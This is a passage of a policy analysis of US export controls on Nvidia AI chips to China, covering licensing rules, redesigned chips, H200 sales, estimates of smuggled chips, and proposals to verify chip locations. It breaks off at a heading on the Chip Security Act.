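Memory bandwidth matters because a chip has to read through a model's parameters for every token the model generates. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. An H200 can read that 48 times a second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second for one user, however fast it calculates. Serving many users at once is more efficient because each reading serves all of them. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has 15% of the H200's TPP but could still generate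 40 tokens a second for one user, so it is good for running finished models even though it is poor for training.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| A800, for China | 5,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800, for China | 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20, for China | 2,370 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 |
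| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Limit of January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 | None |

### How an application proceeds

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell H200s to Tencent, a large Chinese internet company:

1. Nvidia classifies the chip. A TPP of 4,800 or more puts it on the control list, and some slower chips are on the list too.
2. Nvidia checks where the buyer is and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Either can trigger the need for a licence.
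3. Nvidia applies to BIS online and attaches the certifications that the rules demand for that chip and destination.
4. BIS consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to committees of more senior officials and, as a last resort, to the president.
5. BIS refuses or approves the application. An approval names the buyer and the quantity and may add conditions.
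6. Before the chips leave the United States, an independent laboratory tests a sample from each batch.

The review policy sets the officials' starting point in step 4. Under a presumption of denial, they start out inclined to refuse the licence. Case-by-case review removes that bias, but they may still refuse. A government can loosen or tighten its controls a great deal by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

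### Redesigned chips and the 2023 revision

The White House officials who had come from CSET and the security commission drew up the October 2022 controls. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance reached 4,800 and its links to other chips carried 600 GB/s or more. Link speed mattered because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly.

The first version of the controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia needed to change only one number. It cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Neither lost any TPP. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training V3, China's best-known model of that period, on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six FLOP per parameter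 per token the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test for links between chips and made total processing performance (TPP) decisive. It also added performance density, TPP divided by the die's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from selling the same computing power as several small chips. BIS also required licences for sales to buyers anywhere in the world whose parent company is based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That December, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

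Nvidia responded with another redesigned chip, the H20, which fell outside the new rules. The rules covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP of about 2,370 was too low for the first test, and its density of 2.9, on a die of 814 square millimetres, was too low for the second. Fortune (2024) quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company had "reset" its products for China and would compete within the restrictions. Fortune also cited reports that Chinese customers were losing interest in downgraded chips, which were no longer far ahead of cheaper domestic ones, and that Chinese chipmakers were advertising their products as safe from future American controls.

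### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration tried to control AI chip sales worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, while countries under arms embargoes, including China, remained almost entirely excluded. Most of the rest each received a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP per chip. Companies that met security standards could obtain more. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models.

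Officials wanted the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied states. Nvidia and Oracle campaigned against the rule, while Anthropic supported it and asked for some quotas to be tighter.

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS called the rule a burden on American innovation and an insult to the dozens of countries it had placed in the second group. That week Trump was in the Gulf, where his administration was negotiating large chip sales with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Deals with individual governments replaced a worldwide formula, and the number of chips a country could buy came to depend more on what it offered in return.

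### The H20, the H200 and the government's share

The H20 met the published limits, but BIS can also require a licence for a particular product by sending the company a letter, as it did for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had built up stock for Chinese customers and took a $4.5 billion charge, according to Nvidia (2026).

The administration reversed itself after Huang met Trump in July. BIS began to license H20 sales that month, according to Fortune (2025), and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the sales were meant to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The revenue share was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette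 Kress, said the government had not yet published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, in return for a 25% cut. This time the administration found a way to collect the money, through an import duty. The January 2026 rule applies only to exports from the United States and requires a laboratory to test the chips there, so Nvidia has to bring chips made in Taiwan into the country first. The first licence, in February, required inspection in the United States and a 25% duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

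The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, even before BIS issued guidance on them in May 2026. Tencent could thus get case-by-case review for H200s in Shenzhen, while a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial for the same chips. This difference makes some sense if officials worry mainly about hidden resale, which usually went through third countries, but much less sense as a way to limit China's computing power.

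### The conditions of January 2026

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify several things about its supply, the chip and the buyer. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

The exporter must first show that the sale will not delay new or existing US orders for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that the Chinese order takes no foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Taken literally, this is hard to promise while AI orders fill TSMC's advanced production lines. Nvidia could keep the promise by selling from stock or by using capacity that no American customer wanted. The condition resembles the GAIN AI Act's priority for American buyers and would keep US laboratories supplied.

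A volume cap limits the total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau to 50% of the total TPP of that chip shipped to US customers for use in the United States since it went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users by the date of its application, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Those chips would have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI attributed to SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Under the cap, Nvidia has no reason to design another chip for China alone, because a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero. A chip's allowance also stops growing once American customers move on to newer models. Each product has its own allowance, so AMD's sales to China do not reduce what Nvidia can sell there.

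The laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It tests only the hardware, checking total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links to other chips. Given the history of redesigns, this is a sensible requirement, since a maker could otherwise ship a faster chip than it had described.

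The longest conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and pass on the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for remote users. It must also list intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Most of these facts come from the buyer, so Nvidia is vouching for conduct in Chinese data centres that it has little ability to observe.

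None of the conditions concerns the safety of models trained on the chips. The buyer does not have to report large training runs, test its models for dangerous abilities or show that it can keep them under control. A buyer with a licence for 100,000 H200s, the number of chips in the earlier worked example, could use about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model in 100 days without telling BIS what the model could do.

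One clause requires a buyer that rents out computing power to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this seems to stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights, since publication transfers them to everyone. People who worry about terrorists using a freely available model would welcome that. But the clause regulates who receives a model, regardless of how the model behaves. BIS probably had military users and sanctioned companies in mind, since the surrounding clauses all concern them.

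Press reports have already cast doubt on the customer checks. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* summarised a New York Times investigation of two approved H200 buyers. Reporters who visited the buyers' addresses found empty offices and receptionists who did not know the companies. The buyers' executives often had links to firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing the necessary checks. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS had also lost almost a third of its licensing and export policy staff, which left it poorly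 placed to verify the information in licence applications.

### What reached China, and what Beijing allowed

Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, 13% of its revenue. The new licences have brought back very little of that. In the quarter to October 2025, H20 sales were only about $50 million out of total revenue of $57 billion (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025).

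H200 shipments to China also started slowly. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The "very small quantity" he described included exports to Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). A month later ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by Deccan Chronicle (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Those 20,000 chips amount to little more than a thousandth of the world's AI compute in January 2026. The H200 brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July (The Next Web, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026), which means less than $890 million.

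The United States had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but each had received only a tenth of its allowance because the Chinese government was holding back the rest. Beijing's resistance began soon after the H20 went back on sale. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and in August officials pressed companies, especially those with ties to the government, to stop buying it, according to reports cited by Fortune (2025). By August 2026 Beijing was deciding on H200 imports case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and domestic chips had taken over much of the market.

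According to Deccan Chronicle, Beijing wanted companies to keep most of the hardware outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, but told them they could ship it to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Hong Kong is one of the few places that could satisfy both governments, because chips sent there count as exports to China under US rules but stay out of the mainland market.

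Nvidia no longer counts on the Chinese market. Its August forecast assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports the same assumption in November. Nvidia's data-centre revenue still grew 110% in a year, to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to the company.

### Amodei's case for a lead

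Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the best-known arguments for the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. He disagreed with the many commentators who thought DeepSeek's cheap and capable new models showed that the controls had failed. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost fitted the usual fall in prices. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips.

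Amodei argued that if China could get millions of chips, it and the United States would both have such systems, and China might devote more of its effort to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have them for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, they might then turn that lead into a lasting one.

This argument is about military power, but Amodei connected it to safety in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is research into what goes on inside a model, which might reveal whether it is deceiving its makers. He thought well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of that lead to make this research reliable before they built the most powerful systems. The controls make AI safer in this way only if they slow Chinese developers and American developers use the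 time to be careful.

### How far behind the controls keep China

The gap in hardware is large. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each performs about 780 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 12,500, or 0.8 of an H100. The year's production would therefore equal roughly 470,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Huawei's output understates the computing power available to Chinese developers, who also have chips from other Chinese companies, older Nvidia stock, smuggled chips and rented capacity abroad. Even so, closing a gap of that size would take a great deal of hidden computing power.

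A gap in chips does not translate directly into a gap in time. Suppose a leader has R times as much compute as a follower, and the follower's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) grows by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present position after

ln(R) / ln(g) years.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips would need about 2.1 years to reach the leader's current level. If the follower also doubled its chips every year, its effective compute would grow sixfold a year and the delay would be about 1.3 years. These figures are close to the lead Amodei hoped for.

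The observed delay is shorter. Amodei's estimate for V3 was under a year, Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind in 2025, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind the American ones. Nvidia's August results list DeepSeek v4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among the "top open models". The delay is shorter partly because a follower has an easier task than the formula assumes. It can read published research, train on the outputs of American models, and put its best chips into one project instead of spreading them over many products.

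Chip shortages still hold back Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. The controls have probably put China further behind, more plausibly by months than by years. The shortage also limits how many users Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, effects that don't show up in a comparison of their best models.

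### Whether anyone spends the lead on safety

A lead over China helps safety only if the leading developer can slow down without being overtaken. If one American laboratory is eight months ahead of the best Chinese one but only two months ahead of an American rival, it can spend only two months on extra precautions before the rival catches up. Denying chips to China might stretch the eight months to twelve, but it would not change the lead over the American rival. Amodei recognised this in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he suggested that shared laws and industry standards could manage the race between companies in democracies. Export licences contain no such standards, so the safety benefit depends on separate legislation.

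*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Teams are careless when the competition is close, but a team with a large advantage in skill can be careful without losing its lead. This supports Amodei's argument. But the race also becomes more dangerous as the teams grow more hostile, because each then prefers a risky victory of its own to a safe victory by an enemy. Chip controls may both widen the gap between teams and increase their hostility, and the model can't be used to determine which effect is larger in the real world.

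Critics of the controls expect a Chinese government that believes the United States is trying to hold back its technology to treat AI as a contest for survival and to distrust American proposals for joint safety rules. The 2022 controls gave it some reason to, since Sullivan publicly justified them with the aim of the largest possible lead. But China would probably have wanted advanced AI without the controls, and DeepSeek's success gave its leaders another reason to invest. The claim that the controls endanger cooperation is easier to defend than the claim that they make China compete harder. The MIRI treaty needs China as a founding member, and each year that the United States uses chip controls against China makes it harder to present them as a shared safeguard.

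The controls may also speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Huang argued this in May 2025, calling the controls a failure and saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He had an obvious interest in opposing the controls, but Khan and Flynn had warned of the same effect. However, China's large subsidies for chipmaking began years before 2022, and the controls on equipment and memory still limit what those subsidies can buy.

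The H200 is a rough test of whether American refusals were the main reason for China's push towards self-sufficiency. If they were, generous licences should have weakened that push, but when the United States offered two companies 200,000 chips, Beijing let in about a tenth. This makes Lutnick's hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips look weak. Huang's supporters can answer that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had convinced Beijing never to rely on those chips again, and the evidence fits that explanation too.

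For someone who fears AI accidents, the most serious objection to the controls is that they don't restrict American AI. In 2026 they even increase its supply of chips, because chips are scarce and one that Nvidia does not sell in China goes to another customer, often an American one. The controls therefore change where the world's AI compute is but hardly reduce the total. If the greatest danger is a system that escapes its makers' control, and the most advanced systems are American, the controls send more chips to the places where that accident would happen first.

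Export licensing offers some protection that doesn't depend on a lead over China. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so if a chip shortage delays those models, society has more time to prepare defences. Sastry and colleagues wanted compute controls to provide this time. However, scarcity has also pushed Chinese engineers to make training cheaper, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods for anyone to use.

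On balance, denying chips to China is a reasonable policy for a state that fears Chinese military AI. It is incomplete as a policy for preventing AI disasters, because it can give American developers some extra months but does nothing to make them use that time carefully. Someone who expects the worst harm to come from the Chinese government should value those months highly, while someone who expects it from whichever laboratory is furthest ahead has reason to doubt that the controls help at all.

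### Two governments with a veto

The US and Chinese governments can each block sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and in 2026 China's refusals limited sales more than US refusals did. Nvidia could also decline to sell, but its repeated chip redesigns to fit export rules and the lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, leave little doubt that it wants to sell.

The Biden administration refused licences to keep America's lead over China. The Trump administration has also used them to raise revenue and keep American customers supplied, and a meeting between a chief executive and the president could change a licensing decision. Beijing refuses American chips to protect its own chipmakers. Neither government has made the safety of a model a condition of getting chips.

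BIS and the departments that review applications learn how many chips a company has sold, who will hold them and who may use them remotely. The January rule gives an agency responsible for AI safety no right to this information, and the forms include no question about what the buyer intends to train.

A Chinese developer that can't get a licence can buy domestic chips, which are slower and harder to train on. It can also buy smuggled chips or rent American ones in another country, though a November 2026 rule restricts such rentals and extends licence requirements to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. An American developer doesn't need an export licence to buy chips inside the United States.

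## Tracking AI chips after they are sold

A licence from BIS names a buyer and a quantity, but the chips can move again after the sale. The company that designed them may never deal with the customer who ends up using them, because a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller can each own them in between. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies export controls at CSET, told Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that each of those sales gives smugglers an opening. Most of the journey also takes place outside the United States, where American investigators have little reach. Moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country that the licence rules exclude is usually called diversion.

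The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses trade and licence records, intelligence reports, tips from companies and visits to buyers to detect chip diversion. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in server shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). These methods have led to indictments, but BIS is small for the task. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the likely profit from three reported smuggling cases at $140 million, compared with BIS's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million.

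### Invoices and locations

Sales records are a poor guide to where chips are. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, about 18% of its revenue, but less than 2% of its shipments went there, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). Products worth more than $20 billion therefore went elsewhere. Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is legal and common. The figures neither show smuggling nor rule it out, because an American firm with a finance office in Singapore and a data centre in Malaysia would look the same in Nvidia's accounts as a front company sending servers to Shenzhen.

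Nvidia now sorts its revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, which may be even further from the chips. The company acknowledges in its latest annual report that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere other than the headquarters.

### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. To estimate the 2024 total, CNAS (the Center for a New American Security) modelled two routes, small batches through resellers and large orders through cloud companies. It ran the model many times with different random values for each unknown, which gave a median of about 140,000 chips and a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000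 H100s, though CNAS warned that such claims are probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025 and approaches the total from both ends. On the export side, its researchers listed the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then made two corrections: some allegations are false or concern chips that never arrived, and most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. A simplified version shows how much depends on the second correction. Suppose half of the alleged chips reached China, or 141,000. If investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the real total would be

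141,000 / 0.25 ≈ 560,000.

The total would be about 180,000 if they had found 80% of it, and 1.4 million if they had found 10%. The full model gives a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch based its central value of about 25% partly on work on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Both figures are very uncertain, so for 2024 they allowed for 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of 700,000, which they combined with the other method's result to get the final estimate.

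| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's researchers modelled their resale calculation on CNAS's, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Customs data offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, although countries' trade figures often disagree. *Covert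 Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and South-East Asian trade data and also concluded that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through purchases by universities.

If Epoch's central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, slightly more than SpaceXAI was using. Huawei's entire planned output of 910C chips for 2026 would be smaller than the smuggled total, and the H200s delivered under licence by August 2026 came to only about 3% of it. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

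For a treaty, the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate is as much of a problem as the central figure. The top and bottom of the range differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for some 80,000 clusters at the 16-chip limit that MIRI proposed. Inspectors starting from today's records would not know whether those chips are in China.

### Two cases behind most of the count

Nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of those servers reached China and implies that most of the rest did too. The charges have not yet been tested in court.

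The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, but the evidence is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes), in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so are the chips that were supposedly diverted. Some of them might have been in storage, in transit or at sites that nobody had checked, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none went to China. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that US authorities are investigating whether the company smuggled chips.

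Although Nvidia had visited the sites and counted the hardware, the public still can't tell whether tens of thousands of chips are missing. A system that regularly checked each chip's location could have reduced this uncertainty.

### Timing a reply

Phones find their position by satellite, but GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and a cheat can imitate them, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

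1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. The signature proves which chip is answering, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how much time has passed.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Suppose a server in Singapore gets its reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and back in that time, so the chip is at most

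300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km

away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen. It might be in Malaysia, as its owner promised, or in Jakarta. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

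A fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, because its owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early. A slow reply proves very little. If it took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres of the server. That range includes most of China, but the chip could also be in the building next door, on a congested network. A slow or missing reply is a reason to look more closely.

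CSET put the accuracy of timing-based location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about a fifth of a millisecond. Such checks can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two nearby warehouses, and it would be hard to confirm that a data centre just across the border from China was outside the country.

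A location check can be fooled if someone with physical access to a chip extracts its secret key. Another device near the server could then answer in the chip's place, and the smuggled chip would appear never to have moved. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. In small tests, their method recognised the right GPU up to 100% of the time. Nobody has shown that it works across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

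### What CSET concluded

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise and two colleagues, is the most thorough assessment so far. They assessed whether physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four standards. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

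The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, inspections and timed replies, would find per dollar. Inspections never found more than timed replies did, probably because each inspection takes a person's time, whereas one server can check a great many chips. A server can't physically examine hardware, so the researchers would keep inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

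The researchers are lukewarm about the idea. They think a timing system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help BIS by producing leads and making smugglers spend money on evasion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. The researchers also warn that location checks have serious shortcomings, which they believe have received too little attention. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further, arguing that the approach does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

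The case for going ahead is that present information is poor. Even a system that smugglers could sometimes fool would give BIS a list of chips that had stopped responding, which it lacks for most exported chips today. The system would also help narrow estimates of smuggling, which differ mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

Who runs the tracking system may matter more than which method it uses. Because a chip can change hands several times, CSET's report recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, but the report recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer has a reason to be lenient when it checks its own customers.

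### Chips that enforce rules on their own use

A location check only reports a problem for people to act on, but some proposals would have the chip itself respond. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed combining location checks with restrictions on whether chips can start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mentions remote locking and throttling as later steps. Sastry and colleagues sketched a similar control, a lock that opens for a very large training run only after several parties have signed.

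In Farrell and Newman's terms, a location check extends the panopticon effect to chips the seller no longer owns, and a remote lock extends the chokepoint effect to them. Safety advocates have a particular reason to want the lock, because if it were built into every chip it could stop a dangerous training run anywhere, including one in California, which export licences don't cover.

The timing method is much closer to use than these ideas. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated it on H100s. According to IAPS, remote locking required mechanisms that chips did not yet have. If a lock needs new circuitry, it can't be added to the millions of AI chips already in data centres.

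False alarms also do much more harm when a chip enforces the rule itself. Suppose a million chips are in lawful use, and network faults delay the replies of one in a thousand each month. A tracking system would produce 1,000 false leads a month, most of which an inspector could dismiss with a phone call. Automatic locking would shut down all 1,000 chips, perhaps in the middle of a long training run.

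Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, made the best-known security objection in August 2025. His post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in means of disabling chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with built-in government access. Researchers soon found flaws that let others tamper with it, and customers lost trust. The comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper Chip let officials read private messages and a remote lock would not, but the worry about a single point of failure applies to both. Whoever stole the key that authorises a shutdown could disable a large part of the world's AI hardware at once, including chips in hospitals and air-traffic systems. Requiring several signatures would make such a theft harder.

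The government that holds the key might misuse it too. The United States suspended its affiliates rule for a year to get rare earths from China. The power to switch off another country's data centres would give it far more leverage in such a bargain, and buyers would know this. Just before Reber published his post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Such suspicion gives foreign customers a reason to buy from other suppliers, which would weaken the control for every purpose, including safety.

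### From "no evidence" to Fleet Intelligence

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. The following month, CNAS published its estimate that 140,000 chips had been smuggled. Caro compares Huang's denial with what he told senators in December 2026.

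Reber's post that August rejected kill switches but did not object to optional software that customers control, and gave the "find my phone" feature as an example. Nvidia introduced such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, the same year. It is free, and in May 2026 Nvidia was presenting it mainly as a convenient way for owners of many GPUs to see all their chips in one place, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that they were genuine. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool judges whether a chip is where it should be by combining signal delays with data that servers send about themselves.

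In November 2026, during a political controversy over chips reaching China, Nvidia moved to make its optional monitoring mandatory for some cloud providers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no starting date. Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that new US rules had already added another layer of compliance for honest customers. He said he would gladly adopt the tool if it helped them get approval.

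The requirement has limited reach. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs when it was announced, while Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported 136,000. Neoclouds are a sensible place to start because a cloud company can order many chips without arousing suspicion, but the requirement would miss universities, one of the routes Kondi identified. Nvidia also supplies the tool that checks its own customers, which is the conflict of interest CSET hoped to avoid.

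Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee three days later. He now accepted that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, and he blamed leaks in a vast and complicated supply chain. His written evidence, Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*, is more guarded. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Because this claim covers only what Nvidia believed, it could be true even if hundreds of thousands of chips had been diverted. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that recent press reports raised further questions, and that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with any government inquiry.

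Caro argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up, which helps to explain the wording. A company answerable only for the diversion it knew about has little commercial reason to find out more. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked in his opening statement whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang partly agreed, writing that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to do it together.

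### The Chip Security Act

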